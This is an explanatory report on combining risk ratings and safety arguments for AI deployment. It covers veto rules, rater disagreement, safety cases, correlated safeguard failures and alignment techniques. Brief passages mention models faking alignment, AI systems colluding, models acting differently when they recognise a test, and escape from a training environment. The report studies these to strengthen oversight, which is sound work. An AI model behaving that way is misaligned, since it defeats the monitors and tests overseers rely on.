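Bouyssou describes a way to test whether a criterion should have a veto. The analyst imagines an option that is better than its rival on every criterion except one, where it is among the worst possible and the rival is among the best. If the people responsible would still accept the first option as at least as good as the rival, that criterion should have no veto. Otherwise, the analyst narrows the gap on that criterion step by step until they accept the option, and sets the veto threshold slightly above that gap. A developer could ask its board whether a plan rated 4, 4, 4 and 1 is at least as good as one rated 3, 3, 3 and 4.

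These methods have drawbacks. They do not give an option an overall score, and option A can outrank B, and B can outrank C, without A outranking C. Bouyssou also sees little sense in searching for the "true" weights and thresholds. They are conventions that help people structure a decision, so an analyst should check whether the recommendation survives other reasonable values.

### Worst-rating rules in AI assessment

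Some recent methods for assessing AI systems use the worst rating (the maximum or minimum, depending on the scale) instead of an average. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) is one such method for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An assessor rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much supervision it has, whether people can undo its actions and how sensitive its data are. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, as does full autonomy. In one of the paper's examples, a decision support tool averages only 1.42 but is in the top tier because it handles regulated data and scores 3 for data sensitivity.

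ARC also calculates an average, which has no effect on an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues say it helps to separate low from medium risk, but they define the low tier as requiring a 1 on every dimension, so a single 2 is enough for the medium tier whatever the average is. The highest rating and the level of autonomy determine the tier in every case. None of the seven example agents is in the low tier, not even a tool that only suggests code to a programmer.

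Liu and colleagues discuss the objection that this rule is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which now makes clinicians much more efficient. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to add protections. The reply is reasonable for ARC because its top tier calls for outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval, but does not forbid anything. A mistaken rating of 3 therefore adds time and expense but does not stop a sound release, as a mistaken veto would.

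*RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) describes a classifier that rates how close an AI project is to practical use, on a scale from 1 to 9, and uses caps to limit the rating. One language model reads a description of the project and proposes a level based on the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. Six others each look for gaps in one area, such as data quality or the legal right to use the data, and return a cap of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means no limit. A further cap of 7 applies in regulated fields if the description does not mention certification. Ordinary program code then takes the lowest of the proposed level and the caps, and a final model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

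The researchers split the task because a single model tended to give too little weight to a serious gap when the results were impressive. They tested the system on ten graduate theses from one institution. For a thesis on detecting tomatoes, a single model using the same nine-level scale missed a statement that the validation data were unbalanced and gave the project a 5. The panel's data-quality model found and quoted the sentence, which capped the rating at 4. For another thesis, the first model proposed a 7 because the software was publicly available online, and a cap lowered it to 4. Across all ten, the panel averaged 4.5 and the single model 4.7. No experts had rated the theses, so the test shows that the caps take effect but not that the final levels are right.

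*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors write scenarios in which an AI system causes harm and assign each to one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The report card shows the highest level in each group of related scenarios, so that milder scenarios cannot lower the result. It also shows the highest level in the whole assessment.

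A maximum of this kind can only stay the same or rise as assessors think of more scenarios, so a team that searches for a month will tend to report a higher number than one that searches for a day, even for the same system. The maximum also doesn't distinguish a system with one scenario at level 7 from a system with twenty. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a single number for a whole system loses critical information. Their tool also prints a grid of the number of scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and it groups the risks by the part of society they would damage.

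### The price of strictness

A veto is only as good as the ratings behind it. Suppose assessors wrongly rate a sound factor below the floor 10% of the time, and their errors on different factors are independent. A sound plan gets through only if they make no such error on any factor, so with *n* factors

chance of wrongly blocking a sound plan = 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If assessors have a 10% chance of misrating each factor, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 34% with four factors and 65% with ten. To keep that chance at 10% with ten factors, they would have to reduce the error rate on each factor to about 1%.

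Splitting factors therefore makes a veto rule stricter, even if nobody intends it. If the developer in the running example replaced governance with separate ratings for who decides, who checks the decision and who can object, it would have six factors instead of four, and wrongful blocks would rise from 34% to 47%. Splitting can still be worthwhile, because the finer ratings might expose a real fault that a single governance rating had hidden. But a developer that splits factors should also reconsider the floors or improve the ratings.

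These figures are for independent errors and may be too high in practice. If the same harsh assessor rates every factor, errors will tend to fall on the same plans. If they always occur together, the rule wrongly blocks 10% of sound plans, however many factors there are.

Wrongful blocks can outnumber justified ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 plans are sound and the other 20 each have one bad factor, which assessors notice 80% of the time. With four factors and the same 10% chance of wrongly rating a good factor as bad, the veto blocks about 28 sound plans and 17 unsound ones. People who see that most blocks are mistakes will ask for exceptions, and it will be hard to tell which requests are justified.

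The minimum rule has further drawbacks because it produces a rating as well as a verdict. A plan with four 2s gets the same overall rating as a plan with three 4s and a 2, although the first is weak on every factor. Most combinations of ratings get an overall 1, and only one gets a 4. Improving any factor except the worst also leaves the overall rating unchanged. If the developer raised Plan B's safeguards from 3 to 4, the plan's overall rating would remain 2.

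One partial remedy is to break ties by comparing the second-worst ratings, then the third-worst, and so on. This puts the combined plan above Plan B and still uses only the order of the levels on a shared scale. It does not help a plan whose worst rating is slightly worse than its rival's but whose other ratings are far better, because the worst ratings are not tied.

Raters who know which scores trigger a veto also have a reason to score just above them. Changing a governance rating from 1 to 2 raises an equal-weighted average of four factors by only a quarter of a point, but if any rating below 2 blocks the release, the same change decides whether it goes ahead. The descriptions of neighbouring levels are often vague, so a rater who expects a 1 to cause months of delay may sincerely decide that the evidence just supports a 2. A developer could check its past ratings for many 2s and hardly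 any 1s, though that pattern could also mean that teams fix serious problems before they apply.

### How far people disagree about verbal ratings

The 10% error rate is only an illustration, but research on words for probability suggests that real disagreement can be much greater. The best-known studies concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Its official definitions include "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%.

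Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some of them slightly altered, and estimate the probability that the authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the official table, and others saw a numerical range beside each term. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official upper limit. (One of the three sentences with that term contained a second negative, which may have confused some readers.)

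Numbers in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put some of the terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. So the volunteers often disagreed even about order, which is all an ordinal scale is supposed to record.

Each person's interpretation was fairly stable from one sentence to the next, and neither age, sex nor attitudes to climate change explained the differences between people. This suggests that asking the same assessor to repeat a rating would reveal little, because the assessor may be consistent and still use "unlikely" differently from everyone else.

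A larger study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016) reports in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* that people in every sample read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A board member who reads that severe misalignment is "very unlikely", the phrase Anthropic used in August, may imagine a much higher probability than the writers did.

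Organisations can reduce the gap by basing definitions on how people already use the words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that readers understood such definitions better than those of the IPCC and of British and American intelligence bodies. In the climate data, agreement rose from 26% to about 40%, still less than half.

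Experience with a scale does not ensure that people interpret it as intended either. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts and the professionals who write them. The scale has five levels, and the danger is supposed to rise exponentially from one to the next. Users estimated the chance that a person crossing a steep slope would set off an avalanche at each level. Their median answers were 5%, 22%, 50%, 70% and 90%, which is closer to a straight line. The forecasters' estimates also varied widely and did not follow the intended pattern.

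These studies mostly test how people read a word, whereas an assessor has to choose one. Assessors' choices probably vary too, because two people who agree that a risk is 20% may still describe it differently. If "likely" triggers a veto and "possible" does not, the decision could depend on which of them filled in the form. A veto is safer when it is tied to something people can check, such as whether anybody outside the team can stop the release, than to a judgement like "governance is poor", which is open to interpretation.

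### Second ratings, review zones and the burden of proof

The simplest way to reduce errors is to have more than one person rate each factor, but the effect depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. The table shows the results if each assessor wrongly fails a sound factor 10% of the time, notices a real fault 80% of the time and works independently.

| A factor fails if | Sound plans blocked, four factors | Sound plans blocked, ten factors | Chance of noticing a fault in one factor |
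|---|---|---|---|
| The only assessor fails it | 34% | 65% | 80% |
| Both of two assessors fail it | 4% | 10% | 64% |
| Either of two assessors fails it | 57% | 88% | 96% |
| At least two of three assessors fail it | 11% | 25% | 90% |

Compared with a single assessor, two assessors can reduce either wrongful blocks or missed faults, but not both. A majority vote of three reduces both. These gains shrink if the assessors share training, evidence or a manager who wants the release to go ahead.

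Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately lean towards caution. Their assessors make separate estimates, compare assumptions where the estimates differ widely, and then keep the highest remaining estimate. The discussion lets assessors correct simple misunderstandings before they adopt the highest estimate. It may also let a senior colleague talk someone out of a justified concern, so the record should include the original estimates.

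A developer can also add a review zone around the veto line, much as opposition builds up gradually in ELECTRE III. For example, a 1 could block a release, a 2 could send it to reviewers from outside the team, and a 3 could let it through. Plan A would be blocked and Plan B would be reviewed. A disagreement between a 2 and a 3 then matters less, because it leads to more scrutiny instead of a different verdict. Raters might give a 3 to avoid the review, but they would have to stretch the evidence further than they would to raise a 1 to a 2.

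The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is missing. In RAIL, a cap requires a quotation from the project's description, and silence counts as neutral, so a thesis doesn't lose points just because its author never mentioned data rights. The same default would be dangerous for deployment decisions, because a company could avoid a bad safeguards rating by not testing its safeguards. For a factor with a veto, the developer should have to show that the plan meets the minimum rating.

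RAIL's requirement for specific evidence is still worth copying. An assessor who fails a factor should have to name the defect or the missing test, so that the team knows what to fix and others can check the claim. RAIL's final reviewer cannot raise a capped rating, which stops good results elsewhere from excusing the gap but leaves no way to correct a mistaken cap. A deployment process needs a way to correct such mistakes, preferably by having someone else rate the disputed factor afresh. If the appeal instead goes to an executive who weighs the low rating against the benefits of release, the rating no longer works as a veto.

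### When a veto is justified

A veto makes most sense when a mistaken release would cause irreversible harm. If releasing an unsound plan does ten times as much harm as delaying a sound one, blocking is the better choice whenever the chance that the plan is unsound exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the earlier example with 100 plans, about 38% of the blocked plans are unsound, compared with 5% of those released. Blocking the first group and releasing the second is therefore the better choice, even though most of the blocked plans are sound. If a developer can withdraw a model before it does much damage, the ratio of harms is lower and a cap on the size of the first release may be enough.

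The second condition is that no other factor can make up for a bad rating on this one. Strong safeguards can make up for a dangerous capability, at least up to a point, so a low capability margin by itself is a poor reason for a veto. It is harder to see how filters could make up for an approval process that nobody can challenge, since the people who run that process also decide whether the filters are good enough. Bouyssou's comparison is useful here because people have to say whether they would accept the bad rating in exchange for the best possible ratings on everything else.

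The rating also has to be reliable enough to decide the outcome on its own. Plan A's governance rating probably is, if it records that the team approves its own release and nobody can overrule it, because two independent reviewers could check that and agree. Rating the strength of alignment evidence takes much more judgement. That evidence may matter just as much, but a low rating for it is a better reason to bring in more reviewers than to block a release automatically.

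For Plan A, the case for a veto depends mainly on what the developer is about to release. If it intends to publish the model's weights, which it cannot later take back, a 1 for governance should stop the plan until somebody outside the team has the power to block it. A short trial with a few hundred known users is easier to reverse, so the developer could reasonably let it go ahead while setting up the committee.

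## Weak links and layers of defence in a safety case

A veto makes most sense for a factor whose failure nothing else could make up for, but a table of ratings does not show which factors those are. A rating of 1 looks the same whether it is for one of several backup filters or for the only safeguard. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a safety case to record how the factors are connected. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

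### How the claims in a safety case connect

The definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires a safety case to be defensible and to apply to deployment in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use safety cases and describes what one might look like for an advanced AI system.

Under the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, a developer starts by describing the models, software and people it wants to deploy, and the setting. It breaks the claim "this will not cause a catastrophe" into narrower claims that specific unacceptable outcomes will not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the server. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service. Finally, it divides the system into parts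 and argues that they are unlikely to cause any of the unacceptable outcomes, either individually or by interacting. The result is a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. The developer can also give each claim a probability and combine these into an overall estimate, but this step is optional.

They sort the arguments for safety into four kinds:

- **Inability:** the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
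- **Control:** it could not cause one with the existing protections in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one but reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it to be safe.

Claims in the tree can support a conclusion jointly or as alternatives. A developer has to show both that people will not use the model to cause a catastrophe and that the model will not cause one on its own. If either claim is false, the case fails. But the claim about misuse can rest either on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe or on safeguards that control it, so the safeguards may still hold if the developer has underestimated the model's abilities.

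This is why strong misuse safeguards can partly make up for a small capability margin in the running example. They cannot make up for weak alignment evidence in the same way, because filters on users' requests do little to stop a model from causing harm that no user asked for.

### When every claim has to hold

Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without independence, the answer can lie anywhere between two limits:

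1 − (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ) ≤ chance that all claims hold ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in claim *i* and *d*ᵢ is the doubt about it, 1 − *p*ᵢ. The lower limit applies when each claim would fail in a different 5% of the possible situations. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit applies when all the claims would fail in the same 5%.

| Claims, each held at 95% | Worst case | Independent | Best case |
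|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The minimum rule gives the best case, because confidence in the whole argument can be no higher than confidence in its weakest claim. It can be lower, since each uncertain claim is a separate opportunity to be wrong. This differs from a chain, where every link carries the same load and the weakest breaks first. Using the minimum as an estimate, rather than an upper limit, assumes that whenever the weakest claim is true, all the others are too.

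The minimum rule can also rank two cases in the wrong order. It ranks the case with ten claims at 95% above a case with one claim at 90% and nine at 99.9%, because it compares only the weakest claim in each. But if the claims are independent, the first case has a joint confidence of 60% and the second has 89%.

Assessors can avoid assuming that the claims are independent by estimating how likely claim 1 is, then how likely claim 2 is if claim 1 holds, then how likely claim 3 is if both hold, and so on. The product of these estimates is the probability that all the claims hold, even if the claims depend on each other. It is hard, though, to answer the conditional questions without falling back on how likely each claim seems by itself.

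A simpler approach is to cap the total doubt across the ten claims. If their doubts add up to no more than 5%, the joint confidence is at least 95%, however the claims are related. This cap is very demanding, because it allows an average doubt of only 0.5% per claim. Even if the claims were independent, each would still need about 99.5% confidence.

The 60% is the chance that every step of the argument holds, and the system might be safe even if a step fails. It might also be unsafe even if every listed claim is true, because the developer may have overlooked a way it could cause harm. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that five developers' frameworks from 2023 to 2025 guarded against the dangers the companies could foresee but made little allowance for having missed something important. A safety case can allow for this by adding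 the claim that its list of dangers is complete. If the assessor is 80% confident in that claim, and it is independent of the other ten, the 60% falls to 48%.

### When harm requires every safeguard to fail

Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, recommended it for AI and used the US nuclear regulator's definition, under which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the same term for the company's safeguards: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

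If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always fail on the same occasions, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. Reliability engineers often model this by assuming that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*,

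chance that all fail ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)ⁿ.

Suppose each of the three safeguards fails 10% of the time (*p* = 10%) and a shared cause accounts for one in ten of those failures (*β* = 10%). The shared cause then makes all three fail together 1% of the time. They also fail together for separate reasons 0.09³, or about 0.07%, of the time, so the total probability of joint failure is about 1.1%. That is roughly eleven times the 0.1% probability if their failures were fully independent.

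| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | Independent | A tenth of failures shared | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 10% |

The middle column stops improving at 1% because further layers of the same kind don't address the shared cause. A developer with three such safeguards would gain more from halving the shared fraction than from adding a dozen more.

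A weak layer does much less damage here than a weak claim does in an argument that needs every claim. If one of the three independent safeguards fails half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the chance that all three fail rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. This is still better than the 1% failure rate of the two good safeguards alone. A rule that rated the system by its worst safeguard would use the 50% figure, which is a hundred times the system's actual failure rate.

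If ten claims are independent and each is held with 95% confidence, the confidence that all of them are true is about 60%. Dependence between the claims can raise that towards 95%. If three safeguards fail independently and each fails 10% of the time, all three fail together 0.1% of the time, and dependence can raise that towards 10%. Assuming independence is therefore usually cautious when combining claims, but it usually understates the risk that all the safeguards fail.

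A typical safety case contains both weak links and layers of defence. Suppose a developer estimates a 20% chance that its model has a dangerous ability and a 5% chance that its safeguards would fail to stop misuse of that ability. It also estimates a 10% chance that the model has harmful tendencies and a 20% chance that monitoring would miss them. If the two events in each pair are independent, the risk is 1% from misuse and 2% from misalignment, for a total of no more than 3%. If they overlap as much as possible, the same four estimates give risks of 5% and 10%, and the total could reach 15%.

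These figures also hold only if a safeguard fails as often in use as in testing, but someone who wants to cause harm can look for the cases in which it fails. If a set of safeguards lets through 0.1% of attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 10%. If the safeguards let through 1.1%, the chance is about two in three. Collman and colleagues warn that against a strongly optimised opponent, a defence that covers 99% of possible threats can succeed only 1% of the time. Layers help against such an opponent to the extent that they have different gaps.

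### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers had hoped to get independent layers of defence by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, several versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority answer. Swedish railways in the Gothenburg area were already using a similar idea in the 1980s, when two programs controlled the signals and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

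*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, were each asked to write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. An earlier project had used the same problem, which let them remove ambiguities from the specification beforehand.

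They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests, using a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. This left 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. They ran these on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program that had gone through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events corresponded to about 20 years of real use.

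Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the expected number would have been about 127. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so a shared university does not explain the overlap. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million tests, and a particular Irvine program failed on all 323 too. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once in the million tests.

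Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of them in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct mathematically but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot about 180 degrees. Even the group's most experienced programmer of real-time systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

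The experiment used a single small problem, and most of the programmers had little experience outside university. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may fall short of what the assumption of independence predicts, not that the method is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

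The separate results did not reveal the overlap. An assessor who rated each of the 27 programs would have given nearly all of them top marks, and no aggregation rule that used only those marks could have shown which programs would fail together.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Two models explain how programs can fail together even when their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that some inputs are simply harder than others. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines the difficulty *θ*(*x*) of an input *x* as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

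chance that both fail = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failure is more likely than the individual failure rates suggest.

For example, suppose a fifth of all inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on half of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails 10% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.2 × 0.5², or 5%, of the time, and three fail together 2.5% of the time. If all inputs were equally hard, the figures would be 1% and 0.1%. The programs fail together more often because the same inputs are hard for all of them, even though the teams worked separately.

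Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

chance that both fail = (average of *θ*_A) × (average of *θ*_B) + covariance of *θ*_A and *θ*_B.

The covariance between two methods' failures can be negative. If programs made by method A fail only on one fifth of the inputs, and those made by method B only on a separate fifth, the two never fail together, which is better than independence. Developers who want strong layers should therefore look for safeguards whose difficult cases differ. Separate teams using the same method may not provide them.

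Testing can confirm that safeguards rarely fail together, but only up to a point. To be 95% confident that a set of safeguards fails together less than 0.1% of the time, a developer needs about 3,000 representative tests without a joint failure. For a rate below one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to accept it as an axiom.

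Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that AI models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, which makes the question practical again. Versions written by one model may well share more faults than the 27 students' versions did, because they all come from the same training.

### Failures that AI safety techniques may share

Alignment techniques are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and developers often apply several to the same model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions. They start from a calculation like the one above, in which ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten techniques fail together 10% of the time, which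 is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

They compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might cause failure. One condition is that developers may refuse to use a technique that costs too much or makes the model less useful. The table covers the other six conditions for four of the techniques. In human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the answers they prefer. AI feedback replaces some or all of the people with another model that follows written principles. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns.

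| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | May fail | May fail | Unaffected | May fail |
| AI systems collude with each other | Unaffected | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour spreads to others | May fail | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
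| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Unaffected |
| Alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Human and AI feedback may both fail under five of the six conditions, so using both adds little protection against any of those five. Dung and Mai conclude that the techniques easiest to use with current training methods share almost all their failure conditions, and that relying only on them carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering share far fewer, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them, although they knew of no one who had shown debate working inside a leading general-purpose model. The condition in the last row would still be a problem for that pair. The only one of the seven techniques that avoids it is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would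 explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements. "May fail" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same entry could fail at quite different times. Some entries are debatable even by Dung and Mai's own account. Their summary table marks a further technique, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion, but their text describes it as possibly prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and say they know of no earlier work dedicated to the question.

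The study also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques it covers. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the cases that are hard for a monitor outside the model may differ from those that are hard for the training process. The difference would shrink if the monitor were a copy of the same model, or if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test.

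### How car makers combine lower levels into a higher one

ISO 26262, the car safety standard with levels from A to D (the strictest), has a rule for layers that uses levels instead of probabilities. A team can split a safety requirement between two elements, each able to meet it alone, and develop each element to a lower level than the original. Suppose a sliding door must not open while the car is moving fast, and this requirement has level D. The team could have the door's controller check the speed and add a separate switch that cuts power to the door's motor when the car is moving fast, so that the door would open dangerously only if both failed.

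The permitted combinations are as follows, where QM stands for ordinary quality management, the level below A.

| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

The team may use these combinations only if it can show that the two elements are sufficiently independent. It has to check for common causes of failure and for ways one element's failure could make the other fail. If it cannot show independence, both elements keep the original level. Running the same software twice is generally not enough, because both copies contain the same design errors. The team also has to test the combined system to the original level, and the limits on random hardware failures do not change.

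The rule is a list of acceptable pairs of levels. If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the numbers in each pair add up to the number of the original level. If D counted as 5, some of the sums would no longer work, but the list would be unchanged. Adding would be sound for independent elements if each level stood for a tenfold reduction in failures, as on the logarithmic scales described earlier. But the standard uses the levels to prescribe how strictly engineers must work, and assigns no failure rate to the design errors that the levels are meant to prevent.

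The list allows two elements at level B to satisfy a requirement at level D. The ordinal rules covered earlier cannot do this, since rules that work on every ordinal scale always return one of the ratings they receive. The car industry can because it has a fixed set of defined levels and has decided, case by case, which pairs are good enough.

An AI developer could write a similar table, in which two safeguards rated 3 would together count as a 4 if reviewers found them independent and as a 3 if not. Independence would be hard to show. Engineers can trace power supplies, sensors and shared code in a car, but there is no comparable map of dependencies for two safeguards that both rely on how a large model behaves.

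Aviation uses independence in a different sense, to mean that someone other than the author checks the work. Rushby (2017) lists the number of objectives in DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, at each of its four levels:

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that require an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| A (strictest) | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Between levels A and C, developers drop only nine objectives but 25 independent checks. Rushby argues that if the case for software at level A is convincing, the case at lower levels must be less so, and that it should be possible to say by how much. This is one reason researchers have tried to quantify the confidence that a safety case deserves.

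### The dispute over numerical confidence

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a safety case. In most, assessors assign a number to each piece of evidence and then pass the numbers up the tree of claims. Some methods use Bayesian networks, diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. Others represent ignorance separately from disbelief, so that "no evidence either way" differs from "50% likely".

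In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed techniques. Proponents had usually shown one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, but had not tested their methods with controlled experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway altered the proponents' examples and got implausible answers. They knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give working safety engineers reliable results, and concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

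An average, for example, would give 90% confidence to a developer that had fully controlled nine of ten hazards and ignored the tenth.

In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing and reviewing safety cases, reviewers first judge, without numbers, whether the argument is sound. They check that each conclusion follows from the claims below it and look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. The developer must answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that the reviewers are confident no overlooked doubt would change the decision.

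According to *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about software for the method, assessors calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound. Unless some step needs special treatment, they add up the doubts about all the evidence to get the doubt about the top claim. This sum is the cautious limit from the calculation with ten claims, and it does not require independence. Assessors use the result to track weak and strong parts of the argument, assess remaining risks and compare cases at different levels of strictness, but they do not base the overall decision on it.

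Checking soundness before assigning a number deals with the example of the ten hazards, because an argument that omits one of them is unsound and never gets a number. The complaint about validation remains, since the individual doubts are still somebody's opinion. But errors in those opinions matter less if the total is used only to direct attention, not to decide whether a system goes into service.

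Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering requires developers to put a number on uncertainty, even if it is a guess, and to revise it as understanding improves. They are criticising companies that publish no figure, which leaves outsiders with nothing to dispute. Graydon and Holloway worry instead that a figure will persuade people who ought to be disputing the argument behind it. A developer could respond to both concerns by publishing its numbers along with the argument and by not treating a total above some threshold as approval.

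Even rough numbers can show that a safety case is too weak. Suppose a developer describes itself as "fairly confident" in each of 20 necessary claims, and nobody would put "fairly confident" above 95%. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all 20 are true is at most 36%. Without independence, it could be as low as zero. Showing with numbers that a case is strong is much harder, because it requires trusting every input and having left nothing out.

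Assurance 2.0 is also hard to apply to frontier AI. It aims for confidence based on a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the developer has dealt with them. Nobody has that understanding of a large AI model. A safety case for one will therefore contain many doubts that the developer has accepted without resolving, and readers should expect to find them listed.

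### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most proposals for AI safety cases concern deployment, but a model can also cause harm during training if it gets out of its test environment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

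卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the guidelines ask for. The documentation should cover three technical layers:

- **Alignment training:** people and automated tools check the training data and repair faulty tasks that would reward bad behaviour. They also track whether the model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts what it does.
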